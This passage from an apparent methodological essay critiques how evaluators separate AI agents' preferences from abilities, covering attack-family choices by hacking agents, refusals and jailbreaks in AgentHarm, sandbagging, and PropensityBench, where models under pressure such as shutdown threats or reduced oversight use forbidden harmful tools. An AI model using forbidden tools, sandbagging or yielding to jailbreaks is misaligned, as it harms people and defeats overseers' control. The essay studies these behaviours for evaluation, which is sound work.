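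A classifier also predicted which agent had produced a session, using only the ten shares. It was right for 65% of the sessions, compared with 20% for random guessing. It identified GLM most accurately and often confused Kimi with Claude, the two agents with the broadest spread. Lim and colleagues tested it on one session at a time and trained it on all the others, which included repeats of the same agent with the same application and prompt, so the 65% applies to familiar conditions. Training on two applications and testing on the third would show whether the classifier can identify agents in an application it was not trained on.

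A classifier can recognise agents even after their habits change, if it is retrained. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified 14 models from their clicks, scrolls and pauses while browsing. On a set of shopping tasks, their classifier scored 0.917 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a new prompt gave the models a fixed procedure to follow, the score fell to 0.443, but it rose to 0.955 after retraining on the new sessions. The models still behaved differently from one another under the new prompt, but each had changed its own behaviour. Identification shows that agents are distinct under particular conditions, while a preference must also remain stable when those conditions change slightly.

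### Success on attempts the agents chose

None of the five agents had its highest success rate in the family it used most:

| Agent | Most-used family's share of attempts | Success in that family | Success in its best family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 31.5% | 22.1% | 100% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 44.3% | 57.1% |
| Kimi | 23.9% | 29.9% | 60.0% |
| Gemini | 22.7% | 22.8% | 60.0% |
| GLM | 21.6% | 20.8% | 73.0% |

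These success rates cover attempts the agents chose to make (s_i), not attempts they were assigned (q_i). We therefore can't conclude from them that the agents chose badly, or that Codex should have put all its effort into the family where it never failed. Codex may have tried that family only a few times, in places where an attack was obviously possible.

The instructions also make the comparison misleading. Lim and colleagues asked the agents to test the applications as systematically as possible. A tester who follows that instruction has to look for many kinds of weakness, including hard-to-find ones, and gains little by repeating an attack that has already worked. The receipts agent needs only one method that produces the right totals, so it does worse if it chooses a less reliable one.

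Counting attempts can produce the pattern in the table even when an agent has no preference. Suppose an agent looks for one weakness in each of two families and moves on as soon as it finds it. It succeeds on the first try in one family and on the ninth in the other. The families' shares of attempts are then 10% and 90%, and their success rates are 100% and 11%. The agent used the second family more, and had a lower success rate there, only because it needed more tries. The five agents did not follow this simple rule, but any tendency to keep trying until something works will push the results in the same direction.

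Lim and colleagues have better support for their claim that choice and success are different measurements. Claude and Codex each used the same attack family most, but Claude succeeded with it twice as often as Codex. Calculating the agents' choice loss would require their success rates on assigned attempts for each family and application.

### Steering by request

For the other 450 sessions, Lim and colleagues changed the task description in the prompt. They told the agent that the assessment was focused on one family and asked it to prioritise that family, but kept the instructions to use its own judgement and be systematic. The agent still had all its tools and could attack in any way it liked, so this was a request and not an assigned-option condition.

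In the study, compliance is the share of an agent's attempts that went to the requested attack family. An agent that puts 60% of its attempts into that family and 40% into the other nine has arguably done what the prompt asked, so compliance below 100% is not necessarily resistance.

A simple calculation, which is not in the study, puts the compliance figures in perspective. An agent's free shares of the ten families add up to 100%, so their average is 10%, whatever its preferences. Since Lim and colleagues requested every family equally often, an agent that ignored all the requests would have an average compliance of about 10%. The most that steering could add is the remaining 90 percentage points. The third column of the table shows how much of this room each agent closed:

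| Agent | Average compliance | Room closed | Change in success per attempt | Change in tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64% | 60% | −7.3 points | +277% |
| Kimi | 62% | 58% | −5.7 points | +41% |
| Claude | 53% | 48% | −1.7 points | +47% |
| GLM | 47% | 41% | −0.8 points | +4% |
| Gemini | 24% | 16% | −13.6 points | +75% |

The requested attack family's average share across the agents rose from 10% to 50%. Four of the five agents were easy to redirect, while Gemini mostly carried on as before. Codex complied most, even though it had the second-narrowest spread of attacks when free to choose, so a narrow spread doesn't by itself make an agent hard to steer.

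### Testing bias momentum

The evidence for bias momentum is a rank correlation of +0.529. Lim and colleagues compared each agent's compliance with requests for a family against the share it had given that family when free to choose, across the 50 combinations of agent and family. Agents tended to comply more when asked to use a family they already used a lot. Lim and colleagues interpret this as resistance to requests for the others.

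But an agent that already uses a family a lot has a head start. Suppose, as a check of our own, that every request moves 40% of the attempts that were not already going to the requested family. If p is the earlier share, compliance is then

p + 0.4(1 − p)

An earlier share of 0.25 becomes 0.55, and an earlier share of 0.05 becomes 0.43. Compliance is higher for the favoured family, even though the request had the same effect on attempts that would otherwise have gone to another family. Under this rule, compliance always rises with the earlier share, so the rank correlation would be +1 without any special resistance. It would also be +1 if the agents ignored every request, because compliance would then equal the earlier share. We should therefore expect a positive correlation from almost any agent that complies only in part.

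The share of remaining room closed is a better measure. If c is compliance, it is

r = (c − p) / (1 − p)

It is 0 if the request changes nothing and 1 if the agent complies fully. In the following invented cases, compliance is always higher for the favoured family, but only the second involves resistance to requests for the neglected one:

| Case | Favoured family, earlier share 0.25 | Neglected family, earlier share 0.05 | Room closed: favoured, neglected |
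|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effect | 0.55 | 0.43 | 40%, 40% |
| Resistance | 0.55 | 0.15 | 40%, 11% |
| Neglected family easier to steer to | 0.50 | 0.45 | 33%, 42% |

Lim and colleagues tested compliance against earlier share, earlier success and overall success, but not against the room left to move. Their published session records include the requested family and compliance for each steered session, so other researchers can test this without running any agents. According to the study's instructions, repeating the published analysis from these records takes about a minute on an ordinary computer.

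The new measure can also mislead, because it assumes that the agent follows a request on a fixed fraction of its attempts. A request might instead multiply the odds of choosing the family, as a feature does in the conditional logit model. Multiplying the odds by six would raise the earlier shares of 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.67 and 0.24, closing 56% and 20% of the gap to 1. The agent would then seem to resist requests for the second family by the new measure, but not by the change in odds. An evaluator should calculate both, and claim resistance only if requests have less effect on the neglected families by both measures.

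The earlier shares should also come from sessions that used the same prompt as the steered ones. All the steered sessions used the prompt that lists the families and requires a log of every action, but Lim and colleagues took the baseline from sessions with all four prompts. The nine free sessions per agent with the matching prompt would be a fairer baseline, though a noisier one.

Differences between the attack families could also explain the correlation. Some families may need many requests or offer more places to attack, and these would get large shares from every agent, both in the free sessions and when agents were asked to use them. The 50 combinations of agent and family would then show a positive correlation even if no agent had preferences of its own. To rule this out, an evaluator would check, within each family, whether the agent that used it most when free also moved most readily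 towards it when asked. The published p-value of 0.00008 is also too small, because the 50 combinations come from five agents and ten families and so are not independent.

Lim and colleagues contrast the +0.529 with a non-significant correlation of −0.248 between compliance and earlier success, and conclude that compliance depends more on preference than on skill. If we treat the combinations as independent, the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.49 to +0.03. The agents clearly did not comply more with requests for the families where they had done well, but they may have complied less. Persistence would also explain a negative correlation, since an agent makes more attempts in a family where it keeps failing, and the study counts each attempt as compliance.

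The results list 50 combinations of agent and attack family for this correlation, but the study's definitions apparently leave only 49. Gemini seems never to have attempted one of the ten families when free to choose, so its success rate there is undefined, and the definitions exclude such cases.

The steered sessions show that a request redirects much, but not all, of most agents' effort, and that the attacks they choose after a request depend partly on their initial choices. It is still unknown whether the agents resist requests to use attack families they neglect.

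### Why steering did not raise success

No agent had a higher average success rate when steered. Claude's rate fell by only 1.7 percentage points and GLM's by 0.8. If success rates vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on each agent's change is about 8 points, and only Gemini's fall of 13.6 points clearly exceeds that margin.

Lim and colleagues attribute the falls in success to bias momentum, but Gemini's results do not fit that explanation well. Gemini moved least towards the requested families, yet its success fell the most. If the requests lowered success by pushing agents away from their usual attacks, Gemini's success should have fallen the least. Over the 50 combinations, compliance had almost no correlation with success (−0.082). The prompt may have contributed to Gemini's fall, because Gemini's free choices varied the most from prompt to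 prompt and its baseline came from all four prompts.

The design of the test also tends to lower success. Lim and colleagues steered each agent equally towards all ten attack families, whereas a manager would steer it towards attacks that work. In three of the families, no agent succeeded in 5% or more of its free attempts. The study's processing rules exclude successes in one of these three from the count, so a request for that family was almost certain to lower the average.

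To see how much this matters, we can average each agent's ten free success rates with equal weight. The result is roughly what the agent would achieve if it complied fully with every request and did as well as when it chose for itself:

| Agent | Success when free | Equal mix of the ten families | Success when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 32.4% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| Codex | 21.3% | 26.2% | 14.1% |
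| Gemini | 31.7% | 25.1% | 18.1% |
| GLM | 30.2% | 32.3% | 29.4% |
| Kimi | 25.7% | 25.2% | 20.0% |

The equal mix is enough to explain Claude's small fall and about half of Gemini's. It explains hardly any of Kimi's fall, and we would have expected it to produce a gain for Codex. But Codex's 26.2% depends heavily on the family where it succeeded every time, possibly in very few attempts. Its other nine families average 18.0%. The figures are also approximate because the first and last columns average over sessions, while the middle one uses success rates from all attempts combined.

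The applications could account for some of the remainder. MLflow has only some of the weaknesses that the ten families target. Suppose an attack works half the time on two applications and cannot work on the third. An agent free to choose soon notices this and uses the attack only on the first two, so it succeeds in 50% of its attempts. If the evaluator requests the attack equally often on all three, the success rate falls to 33% with no change in skill. A fairer test would leave out combinations of family and application that cannot succeed, then compare free and steered attempts within each remaining combination.

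Lim and colleagues found that attack families that succeeded often when agents chose freely also tended to succeed often when requested, with a rank correlation of +0.702. This suggests that the free sessions are a reasonable guide to which families work best. They may still be a poor guide to the actual rates, because halving every free-session rate would not change the rank correlation. Families that defeat every agent also raise the correlation without revealing differences in skill between agents.

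Codex used nearly four times as many tokens per success when steered. Its lower success rate would account for a factor of only about 1.5, so it must also have used about 2.5 times as many tokens per attempt. Lim and colleagues see the increase as a sign of bias momentum, but it could also come from logging. Every steered session required a written log of each action, which takes tokens to write, while half of the free sessions required only a table at the end. Comparing the steered sessions with free ones that also kept a log would show how many extra tokens the steering itself added.

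### Models, harnesses and newer agents

Each of the five models ran in a different harness, so the study compares five agents and cannot show which differences come from the models. Lim and colleagues say they did not identify whether bias momentum comes from training, prompting or the software around the model. A harness could affect the attack shares directly. If it automatically retries refused requests, the traffic log will contain attempts the model did not initiate. If it stops slow commands early, attack families that need slow tools will seem less successful.

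In a later study, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier trained on models in one browsing harness did little better than chance when the same models ran in another. Training on both harnesses raised its score to between 0.74 and 0.81. But much of their evidence came from the timing of actions, which a harness can easily change without changing what the model chooses.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, set up decoy services that attacking agents had to write to before they could get what they wanted. The researchers identified the model correctly in about 90% of runs across 15 models and, in a separate experiment, identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. They concluded that the harness seems to influence an agent's choices less than the model does. But the 90% figure is weak support for this, because the services also asked for the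 model's name, and the first plausible name an agent gave was correct in 89% of runs. The researchers identified harnesses from technical traces, such as how long a command could run before the harness cut it off.

Their work shows that the missing experiment is practical, since they ran models from several companies in the same harnesses. Running the five models of *CyBiasBench* in one shared harness, and then in a second, would show whether the attack preferences come from the model rather than the harness.

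Nobody seems to have published a replication of the steering experiment with newer agents, although the developers have since released successors to all five models. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traces how six models, including successors such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, solve 240 security challenges, but it does not repeat the comparison of free and steered attacks. Pasquini and colleagues also describe an earlier study that identified the company's model family from an agent's typed commands in 98% of sessions. That study used seven models and a single scenario, so it too shows that agents differ but not that their preferences are stable.

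A research group could afford a full replication. Each session takes about ten minutes, and Lim and colleagues put the cost of all 630 at several thousand dollars. For the same money, researchers could learn more by using fewer attack families and adding sessions in which the agent can use only the assigned one. The proxy that records the traffic could block attacks from the other families while letting ordinary page loads through. Success in those sessions would then measure q_i, provided the agents were trying.

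## When the agent refuses, holds back or does not try

Assigning an option shows how well an agent uses it only if the agent tries. An agent told to use the web form may refuse the task, give up after one click or fill in the form carelessly. Not doing the task is also an option, so the evaluator should record whether the agent declined, tried and failed, or tried and succeeded. The evaluator distinguishes declining from failing by checking for a sign of trying chosen before the test, such as loading the page and reading a total.

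Suppose two agents must use the web form for the same 100 tasks:

| | Declined | Attempted and failed | Attempted and succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 30 | 28 | 42 |
| Agent D | 0 | 58 | 42 |

Both agents have a success rate of 0.42. Agent D tries every time and fails more than half the time, so its developer should work on its skill with the form. Agent C succeeds in 42 of its 70 attempts, or 0.60, and its developer should first find out why it declines the other tasks.

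### What the declined tasks leave unknown

The figure of 0.60 is a biased estimate of agent C's ability because agent C decided which 70 tasks to attempt. Success when chosen has the same selection bias. The estimate is too high if the agent declined the hard tasks, and too low if it declined easy tasks because they looked suspicious.

Without further assumptions, the evaluator can give only a range for the success rate the agent would have had if it had attempted every task, as with runs in which an agent ignores its assigned option. For agent C, that rate would be 0.42 if it failed all 30 declined tasks and 0.72 if it succeeded at all of them. If d is the share of tasks declined and a is the success rate among attempts, the range runs from (1 − d)a to (1 − d)a + d. Its width is d, so testing more tasks does not narrow it.

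Repeating the declined tasks may narrow the range, because an agent that declines a task once may attempt it the next time. Suppose agent C attempts 20 of the 30 declined tasks on a second try and succeeds at 9. Only 10 outcomes then remain unknown, and the range shrinks to between 0.51 and 0.61. This assumes that whatever made the agent decline the first time does not affect its chance of success the second time.

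It also helps to record the kind of task. Suppose agent C attempted 40 tasks that cover one month and got 32 right, and attempted 30 that cover several months and got 10 right. It declined 5 of the first kind and 25 of the second. If it had done as well on these as on the tasks of the same kind that it attempted, it would have got about 12 more right, for a success rate of 0.54 across all 100 tasks. The success rate of 0.60 on attempted tasks was too high because the agent mostly declined the kind of task it does badly.

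Knowing why the agent declined may narrow the range. An agent that declines tasks because they seem too hard probably does worse on them than on the tasks it attempts. If so, its success rate on the declined tasks is at most 0.60, and its success rate on all tasks is between 0.42 and 0.60. An evaluator can't assume this of an agent that declines because a request seems harmful, since harmful tasks may be easy.

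### Refusals and harmless twins

When a request is harmful, the evaluator can test the same skills with a harmless task. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) gave 15 models requests for fraud, harassment and other misuse. The benchmark has 110 basic tasks, or 440 with variations in wording and detail. A typical task requires several tools used in the right order, and all the tools are imitations that can do no damage. In one task, the agent is asked to find a passport forger and order a fake passport by email. In the harmless version, it is asked to find the consular office and report a lost passport by email.

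Andriushchenko and colleagues report how often each model refused, its average score on all the harmful tasks, and its score on only those it did not refuse. They also tried a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. The last column of the table applies the calculation for agent C to their figures, and gives the range of scores possible if the model had refused nothing:

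| Model and request | Refused | Score on all harmful tasks | Possible score with no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 85.2% | 13.5% | 13.5% to 98.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbreak | 16.7% | 68.7% | 68.7% to 85.4% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 48.9% | 48.4% | 48.4% to 97.3% |
| GPT-4o, jailbreak | 13.6% | 72.7% | 72.7% to 86.3% |
| Mistral Large 2, direct | 1.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% to 83.3% |

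Scores on the direct requests are almost no evidence of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do, because it refused most of them. Ranking the models by these scores would place it far below Mistral Large 2, although the two may have been about equally able. The jailbreak narrows the range of plausible estimates of Claude's ability, and the harmless twins give a similar estimate. Claude scored 82% on the twins it did not refuse and 81.9% on the jailbroken tasks it did not refuse. For GPT-4o the two scores were 89.9% and 84.2%. GPT-4o may have scored lower on the jailbroken tasks because the jailbreak made it slightly less able, because the twins were easier, or because it still held back on some tasks.

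GPT-4o's scores also suggest that it may have refused the harder tasks when asked directly. If refused tasks scored zero, it averaged 95% on the tasks it attempted after a direct request, compared with 84% on the larger set it attempted after the jailbreak. But a model can complete several steps before refusing and keep partial credit for them. An average score of 11% on refused tasks would remove the difference.

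Some refusals look like failures. GPT-4o sometimes began a task and then wrote a post discouraging self-harm when asked to encourage it. A program that scores the post would count this as a poor attempt, although the model was plainly able to write a post encouraging self-harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often failed by inventing values for a tool's inputs, or by calling tools at the same time when one needed the other's result. The evaluator has to read a sample of the failed runs to tell whether the agent held back or lacked the skill.

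Refusal rates also depend on the test conditions. A short instruction to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's refusals from 48.9% to 82.6%. Requiring a tool call lowered refusals for most models, so an evaluator who assigns an option by requiring a tool call may change the agent's willingness to do the task as well as its method.

### Paying pupils to try

An agent can attempt every task and still not try hard. Researchers who test people have the same problem. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) measured the size of the problem by paying pupils for correct answers. Pupils at two high schools in the United States and four in Shanghai took a 25-minute mathematics test with 25 questions from past rounds of PISA, the international test that governments use to compare school systems.

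Just before the test, each pupil in the paid group received an envelope containing $25, or a similar sum in Chinese currency. The experimenters took back $1 for every question they got wrong or left blank. The other pupils took the same test without payment. The pupils did not know about the money in advance, so it could not affect how much mathematics they had learned, only how hard they worked during the 25-minute test.

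Gneezy's 2018 registry entry for *Measuring Success in Education* lists final samples of 447 American and 656 Shanghai pupils. Without payment, the Americans averaged 10.2 correct answers and the Shanghai pupils 20.5. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, Gneezy, List and colleagues report that payment raised the American average by about 1.4 to 1.6 answers. The Shanghai average rose by about 0.2, which could easily be chance. That estimate uses only the first 280 Shanghai pupils, but the published study reached the same conclusion with the full sample.

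The working paper also measures attempts separately from correct answers. Payment raised the share of questions that American pupils attempted by about 4 percentage points. Nearly all of this increase came from the second half of the test, where the rise was 10 points, because unpaid pupils had often stopped answering. The share of attempted questions that pupils got right also rose by about 4 points. If the paid pupils had only been guessing at questions they would have left blank, that share should have fallen.

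An agent's success rate on the tasks it attempts depends on effort as well as ability. An evaluator who counts a run as an attempt because the agent loaded a page and read a total has ruled out refusal but not carelessness.

Pupils at all levels attempted more questions when paid, but those whose earlier results predicted a score below about 11 hardly improved, probably because they did not know the mathematics. If an agent likewise made more attempts but had no more successes, that would suggest it lacks the skill.

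Gneezy and colleagues estimate that a similar gain on the real PISA test would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 mathematics ranking. This assumes that the effect would hold in a national sample and that pupils in other countries would not also gain from trying harder. Many countries have similar scores, so a small gain can move a country past many others. Among the pupils they tested, payment closed about 1.5 of the roughly 10 answers between the American and Shanghai averages, so effort explains much less of that difference than the change in ranking might suggest.

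Pupils in Shanghai may have shown no gain because they were already working as hard as they could, or because the money did not motivate them. Another possible explanation is that scores near the maximum leave less room to improve, but the largest gain in the first Shanghai sample came from the best school, which is evidence against it. If an evaluator urges two agents to try harder and only one improves, the evaluator faces the same uncertainty about the other.

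### Comparing an agent with its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure effort without offering a reward. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities towards a given goal. They test each ability a task needs on its own, predict how well the agent would do the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare the prediction with what it actually does:

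goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

An agent that uses its abilities fully scores 1, and one that acts at random scores 0.

One of Everitt and colleagues' tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the agent can measure them as often as it likes. Each measurement has a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and averaging four measurements halves the error. In a separate test, the agent only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record its errors in that test, add errors of the same size to the true heights of all the blocks, and calculate which two the agent would pick.

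Suppose there are four blocks. A tower of two blocks picked at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. If an agent's measuring skill predicts towers of 16.8 cm but its towers average 15.9 cm, its goal-directedness is (15.9 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.5. An agent that measures badly might have a predicted height of only 16 cm. If it builds towers of 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 1, because it is doing as well as it can.

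Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four such tasks. In the other three, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build the towers while random errors and irrelevant text interrupted them, or do all of this without knowing the blocks' heights. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so.

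Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of each model.

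A prompt can change an agent's effort, but perhaps not by much. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than expected from its measuring skill.

The method's prediction is too low if the agent also holds back in the separate tests, which is a problem for any test of effort. For example, an agent that measures every block only once in both the small test and the large one gets a goal-directedness of about 1, because its careless estimates in the small test lower the prediction. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. The drop in measurements supports this, but it does not show that the models did their best on the small tasks.

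A low score can also reflect a missing ability. Keeping track of measurements while planning a tower may be a skill that neither part tests separately. Everitt and colleagues checked that the length of the text did not explain the drop, and according to the logs, models nearly always understood how to approach the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's note about measuring again suggests a lack of effort in that case. But the researchers left out runs that did not finish in a reasonable number of steps, mostly for the smaller models, so those models' scores are also based on a selected set of runs.

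*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same objection to behavioural measures in general, since an agent that keeps failing may be unable to reach the goal. Its researchers first tested their agent's abilities, then altered its tasks. The agent's behaviour changed with difficulty but stayed stable when the alterations did not make a task harder, as one would expect if ability was the main limit. Irrelevant cues that looked like goals also affected its behaviour, which difficulty does not explain.

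An agent may also have a reasonable motive for stopping early. Developers train models to be brief and finish promptly, and a model that follows that training will take fewer measurements. A company that wants quick answers may prefer such an agent. The score measures only how far the agent used its abilities for the goal in the prompt.

### Getting an agent's best performance

Capability elicitation is the attempt to get the best performance a model can give, through better prompts, tools and harnesses or further training. The evaluator makes these improvements on one set of tasks and measures the result on another, so that they are not just solutions to the test. After each round, the evaluator reads the failed runs and treats them according to their cause:

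| Cause of failure | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle unrelated to skill | The agent refuses, believes it has no web access, or gets instructions that a software bug has cut short | Remove the obstacle and run the task again, or count the run as a success |
| A habit that suits some tasks and not others | The agent uses one tool too often, or abandons an approach too soon | Try to correct the habit on the practice tasks, and count most failures that remain |
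| Lack of skill | The agent misunderstands a technical idea or loses track of the goal | Try to improve the agent on the practice tasks, and count the failures that remain |

Counting refusals as successes would give agent C a score of 0.72, the top of its range. This score suits an assessor of dangerous abilities, who would rather overestimate them because a user may find a way round the refusals. A company that wants its receipts added up should use 0.42, because it gets no totals for the tasks the agent declines. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* follows the assessor's approach, basing its standard on what likely misusers could achieve.

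Elicitation can distort a comparison if the evaluator works harder on one agent than on another. Evaluators can also excuse failures selectively once they have seen the results. They should put similar effort into eliciting each agent's abilities and record every run they repeat or excuse, with the reason. A second team can then try to beat the result, and if it does so easily, the first score underestimated what the agent can do.

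Training an agent to stop overusing scripts changes how often it chooses each option as well as how often it succeeds, so the evaluator's earlier measurements of its choices no longer apply. The evaluator should measure preference on the agent as the company will use it, and report ability for both that agent and the trained one. Multiplying the original agent's choice shares by the trained agent's success rates would not describe either agent.

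A model that succeeds after elicitation has the ability, at least with that amount of help. Failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a better prompt or more training might have worked. The model could also be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and an evaluator might not be able to tell from the log. Evaluators should therefore report the score reached with the methods tried as a lower bound on the model's ability.

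### Supplying the ability and watching the choice

An evaluator studying a model's choices can avoid some of these problems by supplying a skill the model may lack. *PropensityBench* (ICLR 2026) gives models imitation tools that seem to carry out dangerous acts in a single call. A model that could not break into a computer system by itself can still choose a tool that is described as doing so.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (such as a model copying itself without permission). In each one, the model gets a task and two tools, and is told that either tool would complete the task. One tool is safe. The instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do.

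The safe tool never works. Every correct call to it returns an error, with an explanation that the fault lies in the system behind the tool. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it does not use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages that press it harder each time. The pressure takes one of six forms:

- a closer deadline
- larger financial losses
- fewer resources
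- a threat to shut down or replace the model
- an offer of more power
- less chance that anyone will notice.

The main score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point. Across the models tested, this share averaged 46.9% under full pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%. Before any pressure messages, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2% of scenarios, while Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, did so in about 58%. When asked about the forbidden tools, the models called them unsafe more than 99% of the time on average.

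These rates measure how often a model uses a harmful tool when the only alternative is to leave the task unfinished, not how often it would choose a harmful tool over a safe one that works. This is useful to know about an agent that will encounter broken tools in its work, but it is a narrower preference than the main score may suggest.

The score also grows with the number of opportunities. A run can include the initial stage and twelve rounds of pressure. If a model had a 5% chance of using the forbidden tool in each of these 13 stages, it would use it in 49% of runs, even if the pressure had no effect. *PropensityBench* reports that many models used the tool as soon as the pressure began, which suggests that the pressure has an effect. Replacing the pressure messages with twelve neutral reminders would show how large that effect is.

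The researchers record giving up separately, much as Andriushchenko and colleagues record refusals, but they still send a model that gives up the next pressure message. A model that gives up four times and then uses the forbidden tool counts as having chosen it, although in ordinary use the task might have ended the first time the model gave up.

The design does not completely remove the effect of ability either. The forbidden tool needs no inputs, while the safe one needs information that the model may first have to gather with other tools. A weak model might use the forbidden tool partly because it is easier to call. The benchmark reports a separate competency score for using the imitation tools, and readers should check it before attributing a small model's high rate of forbidden tool use to preference.

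When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless names but left the descriptions and warnings unchanged, o4-mini's rate of using them under full pressure rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A test that used only alarming names would have made the model look much safer than it is when the tools have harmless names.

A more basic objection is that a model may recognise the simulation. A tool that fails every time and managers who grow more desperate with each message could reveal it. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it believes nothing real is at stake, so the rates could be too low or too high. Reviewers with relevant expertise checked the scenarios for realism, but a model may still not find them convincing. One of the six pressures is labelled "evaluation awareness", but it varies how much oversight the scenario describes, not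 whether the model believes the scenario.

Even a model that believes the scenario is real faces an unusually simple choice, because one tool call completes the harmful act. Without that tool, the same act might take fifty steps, and the model could stop at any of them. A successor able to take those steps would also have been trained differently, so its developer would need to measure its choices again.

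## Estimating preference and ability from the same answers

Sometimes an evaluator can't assign options and has only a file of answers to test questions, because another team ran the test or the developer has withdrawn the model. Each answer may reflect both how well the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones and which answers it tends to give. The evaluator can separate the two only by assuming a mathematical model of how the answers arise.

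### The threshold for answering yes

Suppose a company asks two models whether each receipt in a file is a duplicate. A hit is answering yes for a duplicate, and a false alarm is answering yes for an ordinary receipt. The lenient model has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40. The strict model has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20.

Signal detection theory assumes that each receipt gives the model some amount of evidence that it is a duplicate. The amounts vary from receipt to receipt along a bell-shaped normal curve, which has the same spread for both kinds of receipt but a higher average for duplicates. The model answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two numbers then describe the model:

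- Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.
- The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the averages. It is positive for a model that is reluctant to answer yes and negative for one that answers yes readily.

To calculate them, put the average for ordinary receipts at 0 and the threshold at k. The false-alarm rate FA is then Φ(−k), and the hit rate H is Φ(d′ − k). If z is the inverse of Φ, then z(FA) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, which gives

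d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

| | d′ | c | Accuracy, 50% duplicates | Accuracy, 80% duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | 1.095 | −0.29 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Strict model | 1.095 | +0.29 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The models are equally good at telling duplicates from ordinary receipts. When 80% of the receipts in the file are duplicates, the lenient model scores 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76, 12 percentage points more than the other model. When 20% are duplicates, the two scores swap. A model that always answered yes without reading the receipts would score 0.80 on the first file, higher than both.

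The same calculation helps to explain the calculator habits that Cheng and colleagues measured. Here using the calculator counts as a yes, and a problem on which the model needed it counts as a duplicate:

| Model | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | +0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | +0.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.18 | +0.58 |

Llama-3.1-8B was biased against using the calculator and also poor at distinguishing the problems where it needed one. If a prompt lowered the model's criterion to 0 without changing its sensitivity (d′), the model would use the calculator on 59% of the problems where it needed one, up from 26%, but also on 41% of the others, up from 14%. Changing the criterion would not help Llama-3.2-3B much, because its sensitivity is slightly below zero.

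### Comparing two items instead of judging one

Perception researchers often avoid the threshold by using a two-alternative forced-choice question. The model is given a duplicate and an ordinary receipt together and has to pick the duplicate. It only has to compare the two amounts of evidence, so its threshold for answering yes doesn't affect its choice. The difference between the two amounts has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the share of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2). Both the lenient and the strict model would score 0.78, whatever the share of duplicates in the file.

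A model may still lean towards whichever receipt comes first. If the first position adds one standard deviation to the evidence, these models will be right 93% of the time when the duplicate comes first and 53% when it comes second. The average is 73%, so the bias lowers their score even though their sensitivity is unchanged. If the test always put the duplicate first, they would seem much better than they are.

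The evaluator should therefore show every pair in both orders and compute a success rate for each order. The sum of the two rates' z-values, divided by √2, is d′, and their difference, divided by √2, is the size of the position bias.

### Signal detection in language models

Models with opposite habits can also get nearly the same score in real tests. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on When2Call, a benchmark of decisions about whether to call a tool. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on cases that need a tool and cases that do not. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

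A criterion from one benchmark is hard to compare with one from another, because it depends on each benchmark's mix of examples. Dong and colleagues therefore built a test with a fixed scale of evidence. Each question describes a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The state of the room is a whole number v, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes it by m. The evidence for using the tool is

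|v| − |v + m|

which is how much closer to normal the room gets. A humidifier that adds 2 scores +2 in a room at −2, and −2 in a room at +3. A model that answers yes to every question about humidifiers will therefore get one of the two rooms wrong.

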